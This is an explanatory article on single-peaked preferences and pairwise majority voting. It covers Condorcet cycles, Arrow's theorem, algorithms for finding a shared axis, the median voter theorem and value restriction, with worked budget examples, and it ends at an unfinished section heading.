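# Single-peaked preferences and pairwise majority voting: why cycles disappear, when ties occur and why truthful voting pays

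## The problem with pairwise voting and the restriction that removes it

Pairwise majority voting uses rankings to reach a group decision. Each voter ranks all the options, which may be candidates, budgets, tax rates or sites for a building. Every two options are then compared in a pairwise election, and the option that more voters rank above the other wins. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise elections, and their results, including any ties, form the majority relation.

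With two options, pairwise voting is ordinary majority rule, but with three or more, the results can contradict one another. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the contradictions disappear when preferences are single-peaked. Roughly, this means that all voters place the options along the same line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The condition has since been a standard tool of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

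### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three voters rank three options, a, b and c. The first voter's ranking is abc, meaning a first, b second and c last. The second voter's ranking is bca and the third's is cab.

| Pairwise election | Voters on the winning side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | first and third | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | first and second | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | second and third | c wins 2–1 |

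Each voter's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Majority preferences can lack this property. Options that beat one another in a circle form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

No collective ranking can agree with all three results, because whichever option it puts first has lost to one ranked below it. Option a lost to c, b lost to a, and c lost to b. The same argument applies to longer cycles, since the member ranked highest has always lost to another member.

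A committee that votes in stages will still reach a decision, but the order of the votes determines which one. If the chair first puts a against b, a wins and then loses to c. If the first vote is b against c, the final winner is a, and if it is c against a, the final winner is b. The economist Kenneth Arrow later gave this as a reason for wanting collective preferences to be transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he argued that transitivity makes the choice independent of the path taken to it.

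An option that beats every other option in pairwise elections is a Condorcet winner. An option that beats or ties every other is a weak Condorcet winner. The example above has neither. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the options below it can form a cycle. Suppose the same three voters all rank a fourth option, d, first. Then d beats each of the others 3–0, but a, b and c still form a cycle. This is a problem if the group needs a full ranking rather than just a winner, perhaps as a fallback in case d proves unworkable.

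*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites five empirical studies which suggest that cycles are rare in real elections. But any particular vote could still produce a cycle, and an organiser who has promised to follow the majority would then have no good option.

### Why another rule does not solve it

The natural response is to drop pairwise majorities and combine the rankings in some other way. Arrow examined that possibility in general in the 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. By Arrow's theorem, when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

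- The rule works for any combination of rankings the voters might have.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two. (The usual name is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- There is no dictator, that is, no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

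Pairwise majority voting meets the last three conditions because it respects unanimity, compares two options at a time, and treats voters alike. But it cannot produce a ranking for every combination of preferences. The theorem shows that any rule that can must violate at least one of the other conditions.

Arrow's original version of the first condition required too little variety in the rankings to support his conclusion when there were more than three options. Julian Blau found this problem in 1957, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) describe in *Arrow on domain conditions*. Blau supplied a repair, and Arrow's second edition, in 1963, used the blanket requirement in the list above.

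A second theorem concerns honest voting, and it applies even to groups that want only a winner. A dominant strategy is a way of voting that serves the voter at least as well as any other, whatever the other voters do. A voting rule is strategy-proof if voting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every voter. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, with at least three options and no restriction on preferences, a rule that always picks a single winner cannot be strategy-proof if it has no dictator and lets every option win for some set of votes. Under any such rule, some voter can sometimes do better by lying.

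When only first choices are counted, a voter can benefit from misreporting a ranking. Suppose three voters rank the options abc, three rank them bac and one ranks them cba, with ties broken alphabetically. Options a and b get three first places each, so a wins, which is the worst result for the seventh voter. If that voter falsely puts b first, b wins 4–3.

Both theorems require the rule to work for every combination of rankings. The set of rankings, or combinations of rankings, that a result allows is called its domain, so here the domain includes every combination. Sometimes this requirement is stronger than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie who are known to care only about the size of their own piece. It would be odd to reject a rule for them because it fails when people want less pie. Arrow made the same point about selfish consumers.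 If there is reason to expect preferences of a certain kind, the question becomes which kinds prevent cycles in pairwise majority voting.

### One axis and one peak

Single-peaked preferences are the best-known solution. All voters share an axis, which is a left-to-right order of the options, such as tax rates from low to high or candidates from left to right. A voter's peak is their most preferred option. A ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of the peak, the voter prefers options nearer the peak to those further away.

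Conitzer's *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014; first version 2007, journal version 2009) illustrates the definition with six options on the axis d, b, e, f, a, c. The ranking f, e, b, a, c, d is single-peaked. Its peak is f, and preference falls with every step away from f, in the order e, b, d to the left and a, c to the right. The ranking f, e, a, d, c, b is not single-peaked, because it places d above b even though both lie to the left of f and b is nearer.

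A valley is three options of which the voter ranks the middle one on the axis below the other two. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley. This ranking fails because d, b and e form one.

The definition uses only the order of the options on the axis, not the distances between them. A voter may rank options on opposite sides of the peak in either order, so somebody with peak f may put e above a or a above e. Even so, the restriction is severe. Puppe and Slinko (2025), in *Condorcet Domains*, give the number of single-peaked rankings of m options on a fixed axis as 2 to the power m − 1. With six options, that leaves 32 of the 720 possible rankings.

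With three options, single-peakedness allows four of the six possible rankings and excludes the two that put the middle option last. This rules out the cycle produced by abc, bca and cab. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, sets it as an exercise to check that these three rankings are not all single-peaked on any one axis. Each option is last for one of the voters, so whichever option goes in the middle, one voter ranks it last.

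Whether real preferences are single-peaked depends on what people are voting about. Single-peaked preferences are more likely when the options are numerical. For example, Elkind and colleagues note that we would be surprised if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third. Preferences over candidates are less likely to be single-peaked, because voters may also care about traits such as likeability. Conitzer warns that with two unrelated dimensions, such as social and economic policy, both cycles and strategic misreporting can return.

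### From Condorcet to Black and Arrow

Condorcet proposed in 1785 that the winner of an election should be the candidate who wins a majority against each of the others, and he saw that there might be no such candidate. Ramon Llull had put forward similar ideas in the thirteenth century, but Puppe and Slinko write that nobody knew this until 2001, when some of his lost manuscripts came to light. According to a passage quoted in Vlek's *Duncan Black*, the ideas of Condorcet and his contemporary Borda were also lost. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) rediscovered them in the late nineteenth century, but they were then lost again until Black.

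Black's 1948 paper, *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, considers a committee whose members each have a definite ranking of the motions. Black drew these rankings as curves over a line of motions, and the term "single-peaked" describes curves with one peak. Three years later, Arrow's book discussed the same condition as a way to avoid the impossibility theorem. Barberà and colleagues explain that Arrow classed it as a form of "similarity" because the voters agree on how the options are ordered along the line, though not on which are best.

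Elkind and colleagues say that Arrow discovered the condition independently of Black, but credit for it was disputed. In *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, Igersheim (2025) uses the papers of Black and two American supporters, Gordon Tullock and Ronald Coase, to reconstruct a priority dispute over the mathematics of elections that an earlier historian had called "bitter and unresolved". Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work for years, and Black was recognized only late as a founder of public choice, the economic study of politics.

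### The three guarantees and their assumptions

Conitzer summarizes the benefits of the restriction as background to a study of how to question voters about their preferences. When all voters' preferences are single-peaked on the same axis, there are no Condorcet cycles. If the number of voters is also odd, no pairwise election ends in a tie. The pairwise results then directly form a collective ranking, and no voter has a reason to misreport, because a truthful ballot supports the option the voter prefers in every pairwise election.

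In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa's ranking is hot, warm, cold; Mama's is cold, warm, hot; Baby's is warm, hot, cold. All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis cold, warm, hot. Warm beats hot 2–1, warm beats cold 2–1 and hot beats cold 2–1, so the collective ranking is warm, hot, cold. The top option is the peak of the median voter, Baby, who is in the middle when the voters are ordered by their peaks.

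Papa wants hot porridge, but Mama and Baby both prefer warm to hot, so warm beats hot whatever Papa reports. If he pretended to share Mama's ranking, cold would come first, which is worse for him.

Four assumptions stand behind the guarantees, and they do different jobs.

- All the voters share one axis. It is not enough for each voter to be single-peaked on some axis or other, since any ranking at all passes that test: simply line the options up in the voter's own order. The three voters in the cycle would each pass it.
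- Preferences are strict, so no voter is indifferent between two options. Conitzer assumes this throughout. Without it, voters could abstain from a pairwise election in effect, and an odd electorate could split evenly.
- The number of voters is odd. This is there to prevent ties. Single-peaked rankings exclude cycles of strict majorities for even n too, but some pairs of options may then tie, and the results no longer have to add up to a ranking.
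- Ballots are single-peaked as well, including false ones. Conitzer's short statement leaves this implicit, but it matters: if Papa could report hot, cold, warm, the three majorities would form a cycle, and the method for breaking it might hand him hot porridge.

Conitzer also specifies that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy when the voters submit their complete rankings simultaneously. An organiser can arrange this, and can often also set the number of voters and the form of the ballot. The shared axis, however, depends on what the voters think, and the evidence for it has to come from their rankings.

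## Testing whether a set of rankings is single-peaked

Anyone who has the rankings can find out whether they share an axis. When the options are numbers, such as budgets, the natural axis is their numerical order, and each ranking only has to be checked against it. When the options are candidates or building sites, the axis may not be known in advance, so the test has to search for one, if one exists. Ten options allow more than 1.8 million different axes, even counting an axis and its mirror image as one, but a short procedure avoids trying them all.

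### When the axis is known

Five voters have to choose a budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The axis runs from the smallest budget to the largest.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| V1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| V2 | 20, 30, 10, 40, 50 |
| V3 | 30, 40, 20, 50, 10 |
| V4 | 40, 50, 30, 20, 10 |
| V5 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

One could apply the definition directly to each ranking, but three other tests always give the same answer:

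- **No valley.** The ranking has no valley anywhere on the axis.
- **No valley among neighbours.** The ranking has no valley made up of three options that stand next to one another on the axis.
- **Intervals.** For every number k, the voter's k favourite options form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

Elkind and colleagues prove that the tests agree. If a ranking that meets the definition had a valley, some alternative b would be ranked below both a on its left and c on its right, so b could not be the peak. If the peak is to the left of b, then b lies between the peak and c, so the voter must prefer b to c, which contradicts the assumption that c is ranked above b. If the peak is to the right, the same argument applies to b and a.

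A ranking without valleys passes the interval test. If the top k options had a gap for some k, the voter would rank an option in the gap below one option on each side of it, and those three would form a valley.

A ranking that passes the interval test is single-peaked. If option b lies between the voter's peak and option a, the options that the voter ranks at least as high as a include both a and the peak. The test requires these options to form an unbroken stretch, so they also include b, and the voter therefore prefers b to a.

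The neighbours test detects every ranking that has a valley, even though it skips most sets of three, because every wide valley contains a narrower one. For example, the ranking 20, 50, 30, 40, 10 has a valley at 20, 40 and 50, and option 30 lies between 20 and 40. This voter prefers 30 to 40, so the neighbours 30, 40 and 50 also form a valley. If the voter had preferred 40 to 30, the valley would have been at 20, 30 and 40. With more options, the same step can be repeated until the three options are neighbours. With five options, the test checks three sets per voter instead of all ten.

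The interval test is the easiest to do by eye. V3's top one, two, three and four options form the intervals 30, 30–40, 20–40 and 20–50. V2's form 20, 20–30, 10–30 and 10–40, and V4's form 40, 40–50, 30–50 and 20–50. V1 and V5 rank the options in order along the axis, starting from opposite ends, so their top options also form intervals. All five rankings are therefore single-peaked on the natural axis.

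### When the axis is unknown

Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (2008), describe two situations that call for a search for a line on which the rankings are single-peaked. An organiser may expect the options to lie on a line without knowing their order, and could learn it from a sample of votes. Or the organiser may not know whether a line is a reasonable assumption, and a few rankings will give a good indication. When voters judge options on several criteria, the line may represent some combination of them that nobody has written down.

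John Bartholdi and Michael Trick gave the first efficient method in 1986, based on the interval test. It uses a table with one column for each option and one row for each voter and each k, with a 1 under the voter's top k options and a 0 under the rest. For example, V3's row for k = 2 has 1s under 30 and 40 only. An axis fits all the voters exactly when ordering the columns along it puts the 1s in every row next to each other. Computer scientists already knew how to look for such an order, and the whole computation takes time proportional to m²n.

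Later methods build the axis from the outside in, starting with the options that voters rank last. Each of these must go at one end, because anywhere else it would sit between two options that a voter who ranks it last prefers to it, which single-peakedness rules out. An axis has only two ends, so if three voters each rank a different option last, no axis fits.

This alone rules out many sets of rankings. Suppose a sixth voter wants the project either well funded or kept very small, and ranks the budgets 50, 10, 40, 20, 30. Options 10, 30 and 50 now each come last for at least one voter, so no ordering of the budgets makes all six rankings single-peaked.

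If voters rank only one or two different options last, we put these at the ends of the axis, remove them from the rankings and see which of the remaining options are ranked last. Once an option has been placed at an end, the two ends are no longer interchangeable. The version of the procedure in Elkind and colleagues handles this as follows.

1. List every option that at least one voter ranks last among the options not yet placed. If there are more than two, stop, because no axis fits. This check applies in every round.
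2. If the list has one option and the right-hand end is still empty, put the option in the next free place from the left and return to step 1. Once the list has two options, put one on each side.
3. From then on, let L be the innermost option on the left and R the innermost on the right. For each option x on the new list, look at the voters who prefer some other unplaced option to x. If one of them ranks x below L but above R, then x must go next to R. If one of them ranks x below R but above L, then x must go next to L.
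4. Stop if x must go on both sides, or if two options must go on the same side. Otherwise place the options on the list, choosing freely where the rankings leave a choice, and return to step 1. When only one option remains, it fills the gap.

Step 3 also prevents a valley. Suppose a voter prefers both L and some unplaced option t to x. If x went next to L, then t would end up on the far side of x, and L, x and t would form a valley. So x has to go on the other side. No voter can rank x below both L and R, because each voter ranked one of those two last in the round before.

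The procedure recovers the natural axis from the five budget rankings alone. V1 and V2 rank 50 last and the others rank 10 last, so 10 goes on the left and 50 on the right. Of the remaining options, V1 and V2 rank 40 last, while V3, V4 and V5 rank 20 last. V4 and V5 place 20 below 50 but above 10, and each prefers another unplaced option to 20, so 20 must go next to 10. V1 and V2 place 40 below 10 but above 50, so 40 must go next to 50. V3 prefers both 20 and 40 to both 10 and 50, so it adds no constraint. Option 30 takes the remaining position, which gives the order 10, 20, 30, 40, 50.

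Doignon and Falmagne (1994) developed an earlier outside-in method while working on a stricter problem from psychology, placing people and options on a line so that everyone prefers the nearer of any two options. Their method takes time proportional to mn + m². Escoffier and colleagues reduced this to mn, which is as good as possible because reading n rankings of m options already takes that long. To reach this speed, a program records each option's position in each ranking at the start and keeps track of every voter's highest and lowest unplaced options. Each round then needs only a fixed amount of work per voter.

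The same idea works when blocks of options must stay together. *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (2025) uses it to order parties, each with several possible candidates, from the outside in.

Testing can be harder when ballots are incomplete. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) proves that if voters leave some comparisons open and the axis is unknown, deciding whether any axis could fit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Fast methods exist if the axis is known, or if the rankings are complete except for ties. An organiser who wants to search for an axis therefore has good reason to ask for full rankings.

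### Failures that are harder to see

A set of rankings can fail even when only two options ever come last. Escoffier and colleagues give an example with two voters whose rankings, after removing an option that both rank first, are dcba and acbd. Options a and d come last, so they must go at the ends of the axis, say a on the left and d on the right. The first voter ranks b below both c and d, so b cannot lie between them and must go next to a. The second ranks b below both a and c, so b must go next to d. It can't be next to both, because c also has to fit between a and d. On the axis a, b, c, d, the second voter's ranking has a valley at b, and on a, c, b, d, the first voter's does.

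If the axis is known, it is enough to check the options three at a time, making sure that nobody ranks the middle one last. If the axis is unknown, we can look in each set of three for an option that nobody ranks last and that could therefore go in the middle, but there may be no single axis that puts all these options in the middle of their sets. The two rankings above show this. Every set of three contains an option that neither voter ranks last, because two voters can put at most two different options last. But c would have to lie between d and b, b between d and a, and c between a and b. The first two requirements give the order d, c, b, a, in which c is not between a and b.

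Puppe and Slinko treat this weaker condition separately from single-peakedness on a common axis. They credit Ken-ichi Inada with noticing in 1964 that it still rules out cycles. If the search for an axis fails, the majorities may therefore still be free of cycles, but single-peakedness on a common axis can't be used to guarantee it.

Miguel Ángel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that every failure comes down to one of two patterns:

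- Three voters and three options, where each option comes last of the three for one of the voters.
- Two voters and four options, where the voters rank three of the options in opposite orders and both prefer the fourth option to the middle one of those three.

The sixth budget voter creates the three-voter pattern. The rankings dcba and acbd form the two-voter pattern because the voters order d, b and a in opposite ways and both prefer c to b. The result lets an organiser use at most three ballots to prove that no axis fits. Elkind and colleagues use the same patterns to show that their procedure never wrongly rejects a set of rankings.

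### Why several axes may fit

If a set of rankings fits an axis, it also fits the reversed axis, since a valley read from right to left is still a valley. So if one axis fits, at least two do. Many more may fit when there are few voters or they largely agree. A single ranking of m options fits 2^(m−1) axes, because we can build an axis by placing the top option first and then adding each of the other m − 1 options, in ranked order, at either end. The ranking abc, for example, fits the axes abc, bac, cab and cba.

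For a larger group, the freedom in choosing an axis comes from sets of options that every voter prefers to all the options outside the set. By the interval test, such a set occupies an unbroken stretch of the axis, and reversing that stretch creates no valley. Doignon and Falmagne showed that these reversals produce all the fitting axes. Each such set with at least two options doubles the number of fitting axes. The set of all the options always qualifies, and reversing it gives the mirror image.

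If only V4 and V5 had submitted rankings, the common top sets would be 40–50, 30–50, 20–50 and the full set, so sixteen axes would fit. One of them is 20, 50, 40, 30, 10, which makes no sense as an order of budgets. Sixteen is the maximum for two different rankings of five options, according to a formula of Escoffier and colleagues. With all five voters, the only common top set is the full set, and only the natural axis and its reverse fit. The rankings of V1 and V5 alone would establish this, because they are exact opposites.

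The guarantees about majorities need only one fitting axis to exist, so it doesn't matter for them if several fit. Having several is a problem if the organiser wants to learn how voters see the options or predict which rankings later voters might hold. A handful of like-minded voters gives very little information about either.

### How strong the restriction is

An axis with m options has 2 to the power m − 1 single-peaked rankings, because each ranking can be built from the bottom up. The last-ranked option must be at one of the two ends of the axis. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last must be at one of the two ends of what remains. This continues until a single option is left, so building a ranking takes m − 1 steps with two possibilities at each.

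| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

Single-peakedness restricts some voters more than others. A voter whose peak is at an end of the axis has only one permitted ranking, so V1, who put 10 first, and V5, who put 50 first, had no choice about how to rank the rest. A voter whose peak is elsewhere can interleave the options on its left with those on its right in any way that ranks closer options above farther ones on the same side. For five options, the peaks from left to right allow 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 rankings, which add up to the sixteen in the table. V3, whose peak is the middle option, could have ranked the other four budgets in six ways.

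These counts help in judging how much a successful test proves. If five voters ranked the budgets at random, the chance that all five rankings would fit the natural axis is (16/120)^5, or about 1 in 24,000. Five options have 60 different axes, not counting mirror images, so the chance of fitting at least one of them is no more than about 1 in 400. A fit with an axis the organiser named beforehand is therefore much stronger evidence than a fit with one found afterwards.

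With three options and few voters, a fit can easily be a coincidence. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculate that five random rankings of three options fit some axis 38% of the time. The figure falls to 5% for ten rankings and to about 1 in 8,400 for twenty-five. They conclude that a fit in real data is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even when the data set is small.

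That conclusion needs some care, because real voters do not choose rankings at random and may fit an axis because they nearly all agree. Lackner and Lackner examine this possibility with the Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around one common ranking. Its parameter runs from near 0, where almost everyone submits the common ranking, to 1, where the rankings are completely random. At 0.05, fifty voters with five options have at least a 49% chance of fitting some axis, although the model contains no axis. But the estimates they cite for real elections lie between 0.7 and almost 1, which is far too much scatter to produce a fit in this way. The budget voters are also far from agreement, since they have five different peaks and include two with opposite rankings.

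By the same arithmetic, one stray ballot can be enough to stop a set of rankings from being single-peaked. Escoffier and colleagues take it as certain that the votes in a national election will not be single-peaked, though they may come close. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that measuring how close is often computationally hard if the axis is unknown. For one ranking and a known axis, *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) gives a method that takes time proportional to m².

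## Counting the pairwise majorities: why no cycle can arise

The five voters' budget preferences passed the single-peakedness test, so their majorities should form a ranking. Voters V1 to V5 rank the budgets 10-20-30-40-50, 20-30-10-40-50, 30-40-20-50-10, 40-50-30-20-10 and 50-40-30-20-10, respectively. Five budgets make ten pairwise elections.

| Pairwise election | For the smaller budget | For the larger budget | Result |
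|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 | V1 | V2, V3, V4, V5 | 20 wins 4–1 |
| 10 against 30 | V1 | V2, V3, V4, V5 | 30 wins 4–1 |
| 10 against 40 | V1, V2 | V3, V4, V5 | 40 wins 3–2 |
| 10 against 50 | V1, V2 | V3, V4, V5 | 50 wins 3–2 |
| 20 against 30 | V1, V2 | V3, V4, V5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
| 20 against 40 | V1, V2 | V3, V4, V5 | 40 wins 3–2 |
| 20 against 50 | V1, V2, V3 | V4, V5 | 20 wins 3–2 |
| 30 against 40 | V1, V2, V3 | V4, V5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
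| 30 against 50 | V1, V2, V3 | V4, V5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
| 40 against 50 | V1, V2, V3, V4 | V5 | 40 wins 4–1 |

Budget 30 wins all four of its elections, 40 wins three, 20 wins two, 50 wins one and 10 wins none. The collective ranking is therefore 30-40-20-50-10.

Counting wins is also a quick check for cycles. If there are no ties, the results form a ranking exactly when no two options have the same number of wins. Then, with m options, the numbers of wins must run from m − 1 down to 0. The option with m − 1 wins has beaten all the others, the option with m − 2 has lost only to that one, and so on. In the cycle produced by abc, bca and cab, each option has one win.

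Pairwise voting alone does not guarantee a ranking. Five options make ten pairwise elections, which can turn out in 1,024 ways if there are no ties, and only 120 of these are rankings. Puppe and Slinko cite McGarvey's 1953 proof that, if preferences are unrestricted, any pattern of wins and losses can arise from some set of ballots.

### The median voter's favourite wins

Budget 30 is the peak of V3, the median voter. By Black's median voter theorem, the median voter's peak is the Condorcet winner whenever the rankings are single-peaked on a shared axis and the number of voters is odd. The proof in Elkind and colleagues has four steps.

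1. Line up the voters by their peaks from left to right, with voters who share a peak in any order. If there are n = 2k − 1 voters, the median voter is number k. Let c be this voter's peak.
2. Take any option a to the left of c. Voter k and everyone after voter k have their peaks at c or further right. For each of them, c is either the peak itself or lies between the peak and a, so they all prefer c to a.
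3. These are k voters out of 2k − 1, which is a majority, so c beats a.
4. If a is to the right of c, the same argument works with voters 1 to k.

In the budget example, this guarantees 30 the votes of V3, V4 and V5 against 10 and 20, and the votes of V1, V2 and V3 against 40 and 50. V2 also votes for 30 against 10, but this fourth vote was not guaranteed, because V2's peak is 20 and V2 could have ranked 10 and 30 either way.

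Step 2 requires the shared axis, and only step 3 requires an odd number of voters. With 2k voters, the peak of either middle voter still gets at least k votes in every pairwise election, so it is a weak Condorcet winner.

The winner depends only on the order of the peaks. If the largest budget were 500 instead of 50 and the rankings were otherwise the same, 30 would still win, although the average of the five favourites would rise from 30 to 120. The rest of the collective ranking depends on more than the peaks. If V3's ranking were 30-20-10-40-50, the peaks would not change and 30 would still win, but 40 would drop from second place to fourth.

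### Two majorities always share a voter

A Condorcet winner can exist even when the other options form a cycle, so the absence of cycles needs a separate proof.

Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each of these majorities contains more than half the voters, so any two of them share at least one voter. Some voter therefore prefers a to b and b to c, and so ranks the three options abc. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks them bca and somebody ranks them cab, so each option comes last for at least one voter. But one of the options lies between the other two on the axis, and a single-peaked ranking never puts that option last of the three. The cycle therefore cannot arise if all the rankings are single-peaked.

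If there are no ties, any cycle of more than three options includes three options that form a cycle themselves. If the third option in the cycle beats the first, the first three options form a cycle. If the first beats the third, leaving out the second gives a cycle that is one option shorter. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

One voter whose ranking has a valley can create a cycle. Suppose V6, the sixth budget voter from the previous section, replaces V5. V6's ranking is 50-10-40-20-30, which has a valley at 30. Now 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40 and 40 beats 20, each by 3–2, and no budget beats all the others any more. V6 is the only voter who belongs to both the majority for 40 over 20 and the majority for 20 over 30.

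### Removing the winner and repeating

The second proof applies the median voter theorem repeatedly. Deleting the Condorcet winner from every ranking cannot create a valley, because any valley among the remaining options was there before. The number of voters is still odd, so the remaining options also have a Condorcet winner, which is the peak of whoever is now the median voter. This option goes second on a list, below the first winner, and is then deleted too. The process repeats until every option is on the list. Each option beats every option below it, so the list agrees with every pairwise result and there can be no cycle.

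For the budgets, the first winner is 30. Without it, the voters' favourites are 10, 20, 40, 40 and 50, and the median is 40. Once 40 is removed too, they are 10, 20, 20, 50 and 50, and the median is 20. That leaves 10 and 50, and three of the five voters prefer 50. The resulting order is 30-40-20-50-10, as in the table.

With ten options, this method takes nine medians instead of 45 pairwise counts. But the organiser must know the axis, whereas anybody with the ballots can fill in the table.

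The argument also shows that the collective ranking works as a list of fallbacks. If a budget of 30 is impossible, 40 is the Condorcet winner among the remaining options, so the committee doesn't need to vote again. If a committee votes on the options two at a time, the order doesn't affect the result either, because 30 wins whenever it comes up.

With a cycle, the order of the votes can lead to a winner that everyone likes less than some other option. Puppe and Slinko give an example with three voters whose rankings are abcd, bcda and cdab. Suppose the chair first puts c against b, then the winner against a, and then that winner against d. Option b beats c, a beats b, and d beats a, so the committee chooses d, although all three voters prefer c.

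### Even numbers of voters

An odd number of voters is needed to prevent ties, not cycles. Any two majorities share a voter whether n is odd or even, so the first proof rules out cycles of three in either case. When n is even, it does not immediately rule out longer cycles, because the first and third options might tie. The second proof rules these out too. If we remove a weak Condorcet winner each time, no option on the finished list loses to one below it. A cycle of strict majorities is therefore impossible, because its highest member on the list would have to lose to a member below it.

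Puppe and Slinko show that if a domain, single-peaked or not, has no cycles when the number of voters n is odd, it has none when n is even. When n is even, the winner of a pairwise election leads by at least two votes. If there were a cycle, adding one voter with any ranking from the domain would shrink each lead by at most one vote, so the cycle would remain. But the number of voters would then be odd, which contradicts the assumption that the domain has no cycles for odd n.

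### The collective ranking fits the axis too

If the number of voters is odd, the collective ranking is itself single-peaked. Suppose it had a valley, so that a and c both beat b even though b lies between them on the axis. The majority for a over b and the majority for c over b share a voter, who prefers both a and c to b. That voter's own ranking then has a valley at b, which is impossible. (Elkind and colleagues give a different proof, due to Hervé Moulin, which uses the median voter.)

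The runner-up must be next to the winner on the axis, and the option in last place must be at one of the ends. If 30 wins, 20 must beat 10 and 40 must beat 50. Of the 1,024 conceivable patterns of pairwise results for five options, only 16 can occur, one for each single-peaked ranking. If all the ballots are single-peaked, any other pattern means there is a mistake in the count.

In the budget example, the collective ranking is the same as V3's. In every row of the table, V1 and perhaps some of the voters next in line prefer the smaller budget, and the rest prefer the larger one. V3 is in the middle of the line, so V3's side always has at least three votes. Rankings are called single-crossing if a single ordering of the voters splits them this way for every pair of options. The median voter's ranking is then always the collective ranking, a result that Elkind and colleagues credit to Rothstein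 (1991).

They also show that single-peaked rankings do not always have this property. Suppose three voters rank four options abcd, bcda and cbad. All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. Option b beats c 2–1, c beats a 2–1 and a beats d 2–1. The other pairwise results fit this order, so the collective ranking is bcad, which is not any voter's ranking.

This happens because the median voter can change as we remove options. The second voter is the median at first, and b wins. Once only a and d are left, the other two voters outvote the second.

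### In every three options, one that nobody ranks last

The first proof used the axis only to show that, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks last of the three. Inada's weaker condition assumes this directly, so it also prevents cycles, even when no single axis fits.

Puppe and Slinko give an example with eight rankings: abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, bcda, cbda, bdca and dbca. None of them puts b last among a, b and c, among a, b and d, or among b, c and d, and none puts c last among a, c and d, so there can be no cycle. But no axis makes all eight single-peaked. Both a and d come last in some rankings, so they would have to be at the ends, and the ranking abcd then forces the order a, b, c, d. On that axis, c lies between b and d, but bdca ranks it below both.

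We saw that a cycle requires three voters who rank some three options abc, bca and cab. Among these voters, each option comes first once, second once and last once. To prevent the cycle, it is therefore enough that one of the three options never comes first, never comes second or never comes last. Amartya Sen introduced this condition in 1966 and called it value restriction. It has to hold for every three options, but the place that an option never takes can differ from one set of three to another.

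Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition because the middle one of any three options never comes last. When a town has to decide where along a road to put a polluting factory, residents may like a site less the closer it is to their home. The middle one of any three sites then never comes first, and such preferences are called single-dipped. Reversing every resident's ranking makes the preferences single-peaked and also reverses the collective ranking. With an odd number of voters, the winning site is therefore always at one end of the road.

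Suppose, for example, that sites a and b are on the coast, c and d are inland, and every voter prefers both coastal sites to both inland ones or the other way round. Any three sites include two of one kind and one of the other, and the odd one out never comes second among the three. This allows eight rankings. No single axis fits all eight, since each of the four sites comes last in some of them.

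Value restriction is also necessary if a domain is to be free of cycles for every possible electorate. The six rankings of three options fall into two groups:

- abc, bca and cab
- acb, cba and bac

Three voters produce a cycle if each holds a different ranking from the same group. A safe domain must therefore lack at least one ranking from each group. Any two rankings, one from each group, have exactly one option in the same position. For example, cab and acb both have b last. No other ranking has that option in that position, so the option never occupies it in a domain that lacks both rankings, and value restriction holds.

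### Why a set of ballots can fail the condition and still have no cycle

Value restriction is necessary to rule out cycles on a domain, meaning a set of rankings that voters might submit in any numbers. A particular set of ballots can violate it without producing a cycle. Puppe and Slinko point out that if more than half the voters have the same ranking, every pairwise majority matches that ranking, however the others vote. For example, three voters with abc, one with bca and one with cab produce the collective ranking abc, even though the three rankings together violate value restriction.

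Majority voting can also avoid a cycle when no single ranking has a majority. In the budget example, replacing V5 with V6 produced a cycle. Suppose V6 replaces V1 instead, leaving voters V2 to V6. Again no axis fits, and value restriction fails too. Among 20, 30 and 40, V2's order is 20-30-40, V3's is 30-40-20 and V6's is 40-20-30, so these three voters alone would produce a cycle. But V4 and V5 both have the order 40-30-20. With their votes, 40 beats 30 by 3–2, 30 beats 20 by 3–2 and 40 beats 20 by 4–1. Counting all ten pairwise elections gives the collective ranking 40-50-30-20-10.

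An organiser who already has the ballots should therefore count the majorities even if the search for an axis has failed. Value restriction is useful mainly before the vote, when the organiser does not yet know how many voters will hold each ranking but must decide whether to promise to adopt the majority's choice.

### Larger domains without cycles

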